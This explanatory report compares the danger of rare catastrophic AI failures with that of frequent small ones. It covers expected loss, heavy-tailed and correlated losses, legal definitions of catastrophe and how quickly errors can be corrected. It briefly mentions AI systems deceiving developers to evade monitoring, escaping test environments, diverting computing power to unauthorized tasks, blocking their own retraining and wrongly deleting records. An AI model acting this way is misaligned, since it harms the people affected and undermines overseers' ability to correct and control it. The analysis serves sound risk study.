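# Whether One Catastrophic Failure or Many Small Failures Are the Larger Danger from Widely Deployed AI

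## What counts as one failure, and how failures are compared

Very large numbers of people now use AI systems to answer questions, write software and operate other computer systems. Systems this widely used can do harm through one very large failure, many small ones, or small ones that combine into a large one. This report is about which of these is the largest danger.

Two failures can require precautions that have little in common, as these invented cases show. In the first, a chatbot answers health questions for millions of people and recommends a slightly too short interval between doses of a common painkiller. Most people who follow the advice notice nothing, some feel sick, and a few end up in hospital. In the second, a hospital network lets an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, maintain its database of patient records. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes the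 records along with every backup. Making the chatbot slightly more accurate would help in the first case and removing the agent's permission to delete files would help in the second, but neither precaution would help in both.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how researchers have tended to study threats to humanity's survival separately from "ethical" or "social" risks such as biased decisions, misinformation and leaks of private data. The word "risk" also makes the two kinds of harm hard to compare, because Kasirzadeh finds at least four uses for it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. Two people who agree on every fact about the chatbot and the agent can still disagree about which carries more risk if one means probability and the other means probability multiplied by consequence.

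### Basic terms

A *failure* is an action or omission by an AI system that causes harm its operators did not intend. *Severity* is the harm done by one failure, in money, injuries, deaths or people affected. *Frequency* is how often failures occur, and it means little without its unit. At a billion conversations a year, a rate as low as one failure per 100,000 conversations produces 10,000 failures a year. *Expected loss* is the average harm over a period, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results.

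Many errors never become failures, because a filter or a person catches them first. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, therefore splits expected loss into three factors:

expected loss per use = (chance of an error) × (chance that the error gets past the safeguards and does harm) × (average severity of that harm)

Srivastava uses "failure" for the error itself, whether or not harm follows. The formula is true by definition, but its numbers are hard to find, and the middle number is easy to forget. To illustrate risk as probability times consequence, Kasirzadeh imagines a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice 1% of the time, multiplies by an average liability claim of $500,000, and gets an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This calculation assumes that every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If one wrong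 answer in a thousand led to a claim, the expected cost would be $5 per consultation.

*Correlated failures* are failures that tend to occur together because the systems share a model, a supplier, data or a trigger. Safeguards can fail together too. Srivastava considers two controls, one that fails 10% of the time and another that fails 20% of the time. If the controls were independent, both would fail at once 2% of the time. If nobody knows how they are related, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

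A *cascade* is a process in which one failure causes others, which cause more. For example, the missing patient records might stop the hospital's pharmacy system, which would delay operations and so fill the wards. A *patch* is any change that stops a known failure from recurring, though it doesn't undo harm already done. Examples include retraining, returning to an earlier version, adding a filter and withdrawing a permission.

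*Irreversible harm* is harm that no later effort or money can undo. Srivastava proposes sorting an agent's actions into four groups before the agent runs: those with no outside effect, those the system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. For the hospital agent, reading a record would have no outside effect, moving one to a recoverable bin would be automatically reversible, sending an insurer a wrong bill would take some effort to correct, and deleting the last backup would be irreversible.

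### Three meanings of "larger danger"

"Larger danger" can mean a larger expected loss, a more severe worst case, or a greater chance of harm that cannot be undone. The same two systems can rank differently depending on which measure is used.

System A fails 10,000 times a year, and each failure costs $1,000, for a total of $10 million a year. System B has a 1% chance each year of one failure that costs $5 billion, and otherwise never fails. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, five times that of System A.

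Someone who looked only at 20 years of past losses would usually conclude the opposite, that System A is more dangerous. System A loses about $200 million over that period, while System B has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power 20) of losing nothing. In the other 18% of cases, System B loses at least $5 billion, which is 25 times System A's total. Short records are misleading in this way whenever losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are common enough for a few of them to make up much of the total.

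Srivastava tabulates the standard result for independent trials, which is that it takes 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. At one trial a year, that is 299 years. The same formula applied to 20 years without a failure gives an upper limit of about 14% a year. If each failure costs $5 billion, the expected loss could be almost $700 million a year. An operator could not rule that out from the 20-year record alone and would need other evidence, such as tests of what the system does when its safeguards are down.

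If System B's chance of failure falls to 0.1% a year, its expected loss drops below System A's, but its worst case does not change.

| | System A | System B at 1% a year | System B at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of one failure | $1,000 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of 20 years without a loss | practically zero | 82% | 98% |

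The two systems have equal expected losses at a failure rate of 0.2% a year, or one failure every 500 years on average. No AI company has operated long enough to tell 0.1% from 0.3%, so a ranking by expected loss can depend on a rate that nobody can measure.

That is one reason to look at the worst case separately. Srivastava calls it stressed loss, the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. The test is whether the organization could withstand the event, which requires no estimate of its probability. A company that earns $100 million a year can pay for System A's failures indefinitely, but System B's failure would bankrupt it, however unlikely it was. However, almost any system with broad permissions could conceivably cause a disaster, so a ranking by worst case depends on which scenarios people accept as plausible, and that is itself a judgement about probability.

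Dollar figures also don't show whether harm can be undone. Suppose System B's $5 billion is the cost of rebuilding a wrecked data centre in which nobody was hurt, while one in 10,000 of System A's failures kills someone in addition to costing $1,000. System A then has about a 63% chance of causing at least one death each year, and System B has no chance of causing any. System A is therefore worse on irreversible harm, even if System B has a 1% chance of failing each year and is worse on both of the other measures.

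Deaths could be counted in dollars, as insurers and safety regulators already do. At $10 million a death, System A's expected loss rises to $20 million a year, still well short of $50 million. Srivastava's *R-BED* instead keeps non-monetary harms out of the calculation, on the principle that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this principle is very demanding, since even a very good health chatbot with a hundred million users will probably contribute to a death eventually. A more modest rule is that anyone who converts deaths into dollars should show the conversion, because the ranking may depend on it.

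### One fault in a million conversations

All of these figures depend on what one counts as a single failure. In the painkiller example, one fault in the chatbot's training might produce the same wrong interval in a million conversations, with an average harm of $1,000 per conversation. That is a million failures of $1,000 each if we count by conversation, or one failure of $1 billion if we count by fault. The total harm and the expected loss are the same either way, but the first count describes something like System A and the second something like System B.

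The right way to count failures depends on the purpose of the count. A court that compensates patients has to count by person. An engineer has good reason to count by fault, because one patch would end all million failures. An insurer should also care about faults, because they determine whether losses arrive together. If System A's 10,000 yearly failures are independent of one another, the yearly total will rarely differ from 10,000 by more than about 200. If they all come from one fault that causes 100,000 failures in one year out of ten, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a $100 million loss all at once.

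Srivastava's remedy is to state the unit of every rate and to count separately the decisions a system influenced, the decisions an error affected, and the decisions in which harm followed. Another quantity, incremental loss, is the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated alternative, and it can be negative. If the chatbot's users would otherwise have taken worse advice from an internet forum, a million wrong answers could still leave them better off overall. The same comparison applies to the agent, since human administrators also delete databases. But a human administrator makes that mistake at one hospital, while copies of one agent could make it on the same night at every hospital that uses them.

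Definitions of catastrophe often require a single event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh disagrees, arguing that smaller disruptions could build up until society collapses. American legislators, like Ord, have defined catastrophe as a single event.

### Catastrophe in the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury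 of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and a fall in share value does not count as property loss.

Size alone is not enough. In the incident the model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
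- evading the control of its developer or user.

System A could never meet this definition, because each of its failures is a $1,000 event. That would still be true if it had a thousand times as many failures, costing $10 billion a year. The painkiller advice would fall outside the definition even if a court treated the million conversations as one incident, because bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct. System B's failure is large enough, but an agent that destroys a database by misreading an instruction, while acting within its permissions, may not be engaging in any of the three kinds of conduct either.

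A sales agent running with no meaningful oversight might trick 1.1 million customers out of $1,000 each, a total of $1.1 billion. SB 53's list includes theft by false pretense, so whether this is a catastrophe under the Act depends only on whether one model's repeated conduct amounts to a "single incident", a phrase the Act does not define.

The Act also requires developers to report some smaller events. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be a single injury resulting from loss of control of a model. Even without an injury, an incident can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape from a test environment that hurt nobody, cost little and involved no deception would probably go unreported. The California governor's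 November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent escapes and recommends wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These proposals have not changed the Act.

SB 53 can reasonably leave everyday harms to other state laws, such as those on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes and fraud that the governor's announcement also lists. But its definition of catastrophe is not evidence that single large events are the larger danger, because the legislature chose what to count as one failure and left out anything below that threshold.

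New York copied California's test in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of conduct are the same, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

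The European Union sets a much lower threshold. Its AI Act requires providers of systems that it classes as high-risk to report any "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition has no list of qualifying conduct. If the painkiller chatbot were a high-risk system, its first fatal answer would count. The reports also have a different purpose. The European Commission wants them in order to detect risks early, and a threshold of 50 casualties would be too high for that. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized many of the terms as vague.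 An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The European deadlines take account of both size and spread. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers generally have 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" of laws that protect individuals. The Commission's draft guidance also offers a way to count a chatbot's mistakes together. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, a significant drop in a system's accuracy may itself be an incident or malfunction. Such a drop can consist of thousands of wrong answers, none serious enough to report alone.

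## The mathematics of rare large losses and frequent small ones

Every failure costs $1,000 in System A and $5 billion in System B, but most real systems have failures of many sizes. Whether small failures or a few large ones make up most of the total loss depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger, and on whether they happen independently.

### How quickly large losses become rare

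Suppose System A still has 10,000 failures a year with an average cost of $1,000, but the cost now varies. If the costs follow an *exponential distribution*, the chance that a failure costs more than a given amount is divided by about 2.7 for each $1,000 added to that amount. One failure in 22,000 then costs more than $10,000, and a failure costing more than $100,000 practically never happens.

If the costs follow a *Pareto distribution*, it is each doubling of severity, and not each extra $1,000, that divides the chance by a fixed amount:

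chance that a failure costs at least x = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a is the *tail index*. A lower tail index means large losses are more common. With a = 1.5 and the same $1,000 average, one failure in 164 costs more than $10,000 and one in 5,200 costs more than $100,000.

The textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution. Every Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, but only in some do a few events make up much of the total. For a Pareto distribution with *a* > 1, the worst fraction *q* of events accounts for a share *q*^(1 − 1/*a*) of the expected total. The table applies this formula to the worst 1% of failures and to the worst one in a million, which System A would have about once a century.

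| Distribution of costs | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 0.001% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 66% | 28% |

At a = 3, the worst 1% of failures account for a slightly smaller share of the expected loss than in the exponential case, even though the distribution is heavy-tailed. At a = 1.1, more than a quarter of the expected loss comes from failures that happen about once a century, so even a careful 20-year record would probably contain none of them.

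The average is infinite when a is 1 or less. At a = 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges. Real losses have a limit, if only because there is a limited amount of property to destroy, but the average then depends heavily on that limit, so estimating the expected loss requires first estimating the largest possible one. With a = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the average loss is about $75,000 if losses are capped at $1 billion and $311,000 if they are capped at $1 trillion.

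### The single big jump

When a year's losses are far higher than usual, the cause could be many failures that were each somewhat worse than normal, or one that was enormously worse. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference with a class of 50 students. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably a bit taller than average. If they have a million Instagram followers between them, one student is probably a celebrity with nearly all the followers. Wierman calls the first explanation a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

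The mathematical version is the *principle of a single big jump*, which Nair and colleagues' textbook also covers. For n independent losses from the same distribution, and a very large amount t:

chance that the total exceeds t ≈ n × chance that one loss exceeds t

The right-hand side is also approximately the chance that the largest loss exceeds t by itself. Because the total and the largest loss have almost the same chance of exceeding t, a huge total nearly always comes from one huge loss. This holds for subexponential distributions, a class that includes the Pareto and most other heavy-tailed distributions in common use.

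System A loses $10 million in an average year. If the cost of each failure follows an exponential distribution, the yearly total rarely differs from that by more than a few hundred thousand dollars, and a $20 million year is practically impossible. If the costs follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, a $20 million year happens about once in 500 years, almost always because a single failure cost around $10 million. Even then, the worst 1% of failures account for only 22% of the expected loss, so the system can lose most of its money through small failures although its worst year results from one large failure.

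Heavy tails also weaken insurance, which works by pooling many losses so that they average out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that their losses could become heavy-tailed and that pooling fails completely if the tail is heavy enough. By the single-jump formula, the chance that the average of 100 Pareto losses exceeds some very high amount is about 100^(1 − a) times the chance for a single loss. Pooling therefore cuts the chance by 90% at a = 1.5 but by only 37% at a = 1.1, and it stops helping at a = 1. At a = 0.8, pooling makes the chance two and a half times as large.

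### Why correlation turns small failures into a large one

The single-jump principle assumes that losses are independent. Copies of one AI model don't fail independently, so their failures can add up to a very large loss even if each one is small. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) describes the worst cyber losses this way, as events in which many companies lose money at once.

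Suppose N copies of a model make errors of variance σ², and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening AI benchmarks, derives an equivalent formula. Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With ρ = 0.1 and a million copies, the variance is 0.1000009σ², almost all of it from the shared part. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 0.000001σ².

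This can also be expressed as an effective number of independent copies, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a million copies and a billion copies are each equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

Suppose each of the million copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, 10,000 fail per day, whatever the correlation. Srivastava makes the same point about money, that expected losses add up and dependence affects only everything other than the average. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 31,000, compared with about 100 if the copies were independent.

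*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of how such a correlation might arise. All the copies share one outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise they err independently. In the example, the copies share an outcome on one day in ten, and that outcome is failure 1% of the time. All million copies therefore fail together about once every three years.

However, the same correlation can also arise from a much milder pattern. Suppose that about 109,000 copies fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other days. The average is still 10,000 a day and ρ is still 0.1, but the worst day is only about a ninth as bad. We therefore can't work out how bad the worst day could be from the correlations between models that experiments have measured. We also need to know what the copies share and what could trigger it.

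Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how a shared trigger affects losses in the worst years. Suppose each agent loses an average of $10 a year through its own independent failures, and there is a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that costs $1,000 per agent. The expected loss is $20 per agent per year. Under their formula, as the number of agents grows, the average loss over the worst 5% of years approaches $210 per agent. Without the shared failure, it would fall towards $10. Nagaraj and Lee, who are economists in the Federal Reserve system, conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove this part of the risk. Both their parameters and the ones I use here are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

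### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often rely on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard.

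Even a small overlap in the safeguards' weaknesses removes most of the benefit of using several. If one case in 1,000 involves a weakness that all ten safeguards share, the chance of total failure is about one in 1,000, which is 10 million times the chance with independent safeguards. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not lower the chance of total failure.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in a system's capabilities. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure conditions, though with noticeable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how correlated the failures are, but it supports their advice to value a safeguard partly for how differently it fails. A fairly unreliable safeguard that fails independently can add more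 protection than a second copy of a better one.

### How small incidents can cause a common loss

Frequent small failures can also matter because each one is a chance for something much worse to happen. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI agents that divert computing power to unauthorized tasks. Several firms rely on the same software service, and most incidents affect only one firm, but occasionally one disrupts the service for everybody. If incidents arrive at random and each has the same independent chance of causing such a common loss, then

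chance of a common loss = 1 − exp(−expected number of incidents × chance per incident)

If 10,000 incidents occur each year and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% in a year and 63% over ten years.

If System A's failures carried this risk, and the common loss cost $5 billion, the expected common loss would be about $480 million a year, compared with $10 million from the small failures. The two amounts would be equal if the chance of a common loss per incident were about 1 in 5 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that would take about 15 million incidents without a common loss, or 1,500 years of System A's operation.

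In this model, halving the number of small incidents reduces the chance of catastrophe as much as halving the danger of each one. This is a good reason to take small failures seriously, but only if large losses start in the same way as small ones. Correcting a chatbot's dosing advice, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting backups. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. If all 10,000 incidents repeat one fault that either can or cannot cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe could be as low as 1 in 100,000 for the whole year.

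Small failures can also cascade. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that depend on one another, where each compromised agent compromises β others on average. If β is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 10 agents on average, however large the fleet. If β is 1.1, most outbreaks still die out, but about 18% of them spread to about 18% of the fleet, or roughly 180,000 agents in a fleet of a million.

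Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak from one starting point to about 18,000 agents. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker could get around this limit by starting an outbreak in every group. Their model also assumes that connections between agents are random, but real networks often have a few heavily connected hubs.

### Whether AI losses have heavy tails

One reason to expect heavy tails from AI failures is that severity is often the product of several factors. The harm from a faulty model depends on how many people use it, how many decisions each of them makes with it before it is patched, and how much harm each decision does. Wierman shows that the product of just two independent, exponentially distributed quantities is heavy-tailed. If each has an average of 1, both exceed 10 about once in 500 million cases, so their product exceeds 100 at least that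 often. A single exponentially distributed quantity with the same average exceeds 100 less than once in 10^43 cases.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that heavy tails could also come from thresholds. In the model, a single quantity varies at random, which might represent computing power, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above that value, the safe state is no longer stable, and the system jumps to a distant state with a large loss. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extreme loss is closely tied to the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses roughly follow a Pareto distribution.

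The conclusion depends on how losses behave beyond the threshold, and Perrier's main theorem makes two incompatible assumptions about this. One part of the theorem assumes that losses grow as the system moves further past the threshold. The losses then have a heavy tail only if the random quantity varies widely enough. For example, if losses are proportional to the distance past the threshold and that distance is exponentially distributed, the losses are exponentially distributed too, so they don't have a heavy tail.

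In the other part, losses are unlimited at the threshold and shrink with distance from it. This can produce a heavy tail even when the random quantity has a light one, but it means a system barely over the threshold does the most damage. Perrier's formula also places the largest losses on the wrong side of the cutoff in this case.

Perrier's argument is a theoretical model that uses no data on AI losses. It shows how a threshold could produce heavy tails under certain assumptions, but not that any AI system has such a threshold. Perrier also does not specify what the critical quantity would be in a real system.

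A companion paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), suggests a way to proceed without data. It takes the losses of a similar older technology and adds a small chance of an extreme loss, which experts choose by judgement. That choice can determine the answer. If 99.9% of failures cost $1,000 on average and 0.1% cost $1 million on average, the rare failures account for half of the expected loss, but a record of 3,000 failures would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

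*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) likewise finds too little historical data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster, and suggests using data on cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead. Other technologies, such as power grids and nuclear plants, have longer loss records, but researchers have often mistakenly reported heavy tails. Nair and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which early studies report heavy tails throughout a field and more careful statistics later refute some of them. *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), a blog post about one such check, reports that 7 of 24 quantities said to follow power laws, the pattern of a Pareto tail, clearly did not.

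### Losses that end the game

Expected loss is most useful when good and bad results can balance out over many years. If nobody can recover from a loss, later years can't offset it. With a 1% chance of such a loss each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%.

An investment might grow by 10% in 99% of years and lose everything in the other 1%. Its expected value grows by 8.9% a year, and after a century it is about 5,000 times the original stake. Yet 63% of investors who keep all their money in it for a century end up with nothing. Someone who spreads money over many such investments can benefit from the average, but humanity can't spread its risk this way because it has only one planet.

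In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues argue that a risk of ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, belongs in a separate category and should not be averaged with ordinary costs and benefits. They base their case against genetically modified crops on this argument. Their principle applies to ruin on a global scale. A bankrupt gambler can earn more money, and an economy can likewise survive the bankruptcy of one AI company. Kurt Cobb's article *Ruin is forever*, published by Resilience, defends the argument on the grounds that destroying all life is more than ten times worse than destroying a tenth of it.

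Critics object that the principle forbids too much. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) cites the physicist David Deutsch, who calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism". The Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs* argues that the case for ruin rests largely on speculation yet leads to what is essentially a ban. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to disaster, so a rule that treats every such possibility as infinitely bad would forbid nearly all of them.

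I think the best objection is that the risk of using a technology has to be compared with the risk of not using it. It comes from another article from the Genetic Literacy Project, which campaigns for biotechnology.

Suppose the yearly chance of ruin from all causes is 1%, and a new technology adds 0.1 percentage points to it but removes 0.2 points by reducing another danger, such as pandemics. The yearly chance falls to 0.9%, and the chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to about 40%. A ban on any technology that could cause ruin would rule this one out and leave people less safe.

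The comparison keeps the most persuasive part of Taleb and colleagues' argument, because it weighs one chance of ruin against another, not against money. It still requires estimating very small probabilities, which is as hard here as it was for System B.

The 37% figure also assumes that the yearly chance of ruin never changes. If it stayed at 1%, ruin would eventually be almost certain, but if it started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%.

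## Whether errors can be corrected before the damage grows

If the painkiller chatbot starts recommending the wrong dosing interval and its developer fixes the fault within an hour, few people will have taken the advice. If the fix takes a year, a million people might have. The speed of the fix makes no difference for the hospital agent, because it can delete the last backup in a single action and no later change to the agent will restore the records.

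### Low-stakes decisions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions and care mainly about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Such a system doesn't have to be good from the start. It makes decisions, people find out which ones went badly, and the developer retrains it on those results. When circumstances change, its performance drops for a while and then recovers as new data arrives. Developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case before release, since the mistakes do little damage.

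Christiano introduced this setting to simplify a research problem, not to describe how companies use AI. If retraining deals with unfamiliar situations, the remaining problem is finding a good training objective. The setting also excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If an agent could block its own retraining, its errors could continue indefinitely, even if each one was small.

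### A limit on total harm

Christiano compares the system with an *aligned* one, meaning one that acts as people want. The *shortfall* is the difference between the total value that the two would produce. The goal is a shortfall of at most the order of

s · k · √T

- *s* is the stakes of a decision: the most that one decision can change the total outcome, assuming aligned decisions from then on. (Christiano writes it as ρ.)
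- *k* is the correction delay, counted in decisions. What happens at one decision can first influence the system's behavior *k* decisions later.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

"Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

All the later consequences of a decision count towards *s*. If a deleted backup causes trouble for ten years, *s* includes all ten. Counting them all also lets us bound the total shortfall. If we start with a series of aligned decisions and replace them, one at a time, with what the system really did, each replacement changes the total by at most *s*. These changes add up to the shortfall, which therefore can't exceed *s* × *T*.

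Suppose one decision can do at most $500 of harm, and the system makes 20,000 decisions between the first error and a working patch. One fault can then do at most $10 million of harm ($500 × 20,000), and only if every decision goes as badly as possible. If the fault affects one decision in a hundred, the limit is $100,000.

Because *k* counts decisions, it grows with use. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day takes 20 days to make 20,000, but one that makes a million a day takes 29 minutes. If a system is used a thousand times more, its developer has to patch faults a thousand times faster to keep the same exposure.

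The factor √*T* covers the system's whole life, during which new faults keep appearing. If the system never learned, its shortfall would grow in proportion to *T*. When the shortfall grows in proportion to √*T* instead, a hundred times as many decisions produce ten times the shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision falls by 90%.

This square root comes from *online learning*, the study of systems that learn while they make decisions. Researchers in this field measure *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A simple method called gradient descent adjusts the model slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. With immediate feedback, its regret is at most

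D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where η is the size of each adjustment, D is the greatest distance between two possible settings of the model, and G is the steepest slope of the loss. If the adjustments are small, the first term is large, because the model takes a long time to reach a good setting. If they are large, the second term is large, because the model overreacts to each case. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which gives a regret of at most D·G·√T. The product D·G limits how much the choice of setting can change one decision's loss, so it plays the role of *s*.

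Christiano's formula can be tightened. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces a better result to work from 2002, in which *k* separate learners take turns, each making every *k*-th decision. Each learner has the result of its last decision before it makes its next one, so it effectively has no delay. Each makes T/k decisions with regret of order √(T/k), so the *k* learners together have regret of order √(kT). No method can improve on that rate for a fixed delay. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the same rate for a single learner that uses a generalized form of gradient descent.

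With stakes of $500 per decision, a delay (k) of 20,000, a billion decisions (T) and a constant factor of 1, Christiano's formula, k√T, allows a shortfall of $316 billion. That is hardly a guarantee, since the worst possible total is $500 billion. The tighter formula, √(kT), allows $2.2 billion, or about $2.24 per decision.

Delays also vary in practice. A bad answer about a recipe is obvious the same evening, but bad advice about a pension may take 30 years to cause harm. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can ignore a few very late results and lose only about one decision's stakes for each, which is a small loss when *s* is $500.

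### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

These results require the loss to be *convex*, which means roughly that its graph is shaped like a bowl. Every downhill step in a bowl leads towards the lowest level, so a learner that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck above it. Averaging two equally good settings also gives a setting that is at least as good.

Neural networks don't have this property. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change its answers. But averaging the connection strengths of the original and swapped versions usually produces a worse network. The loss therefore has many separate valleys, and gradient descent can end up in a poor one.

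Without convexity, minimizing regret is computationally hard. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic method can guarantee an average regret that shrinks to zero. They recover the √T rate with a method that adds random noise to the record of past losses and then picks the model that does best on the result. The method requires an optimizer that can find nearly the best model for any such record. They consider this reasonable because ordinary training seems to find nearly optimal settings even for large networks. But their guarantee weakens as models grow. All else equal, a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs a billion times as many decisions to guarantee the same average regret.

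Christiano acknowledges that there is no proof for neural networks but expects a similar limit to hold. If training can't find the best model, it can't find the best aligned model either, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a developer can keep retraining a system for as long as it is in use.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) from each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The two smallest, with 5 million and 12 million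 parameters, began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh.

The largest model in the study had 314 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect that size alone will only postpone the problem. If they are right, *k* is not a constant, and a fault that takes one round of retraining to fix today might take more in a system that has been learning for years. Developers could still use patches that don't require learning, such as returning to an earlier version, adding a filter or withdrawing a permission.

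### When one error is too many

If one decision can move $1 billion, a single error can lose 100 times the $10 million exposure in the earlier example, even if the developer corrects the system before its next decision. Faster correction can prevent a second such error but not the first. The only remedies are to make the first error less likely or to reduce the harm it can do.

The √T guarantee is inadequate in such cases. Over a million decisions, it allows a shortfall of about 1,000 times *s*, which is acceptable if *s* is $500 but not if *s* is the destruction of a company. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore give the learner a different objective, based on the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Under this objective, tiny risks build up over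 many decisions, as a yearly risk of ruin does over a century.

Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. They first prove that, in the worst case, the learner either keeps asking for help just as often or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. They then show that the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, if two conditions hold. The mentor's behavior must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary low-stakes setting, and what is safe in one situation must usually be safe in similar ones.

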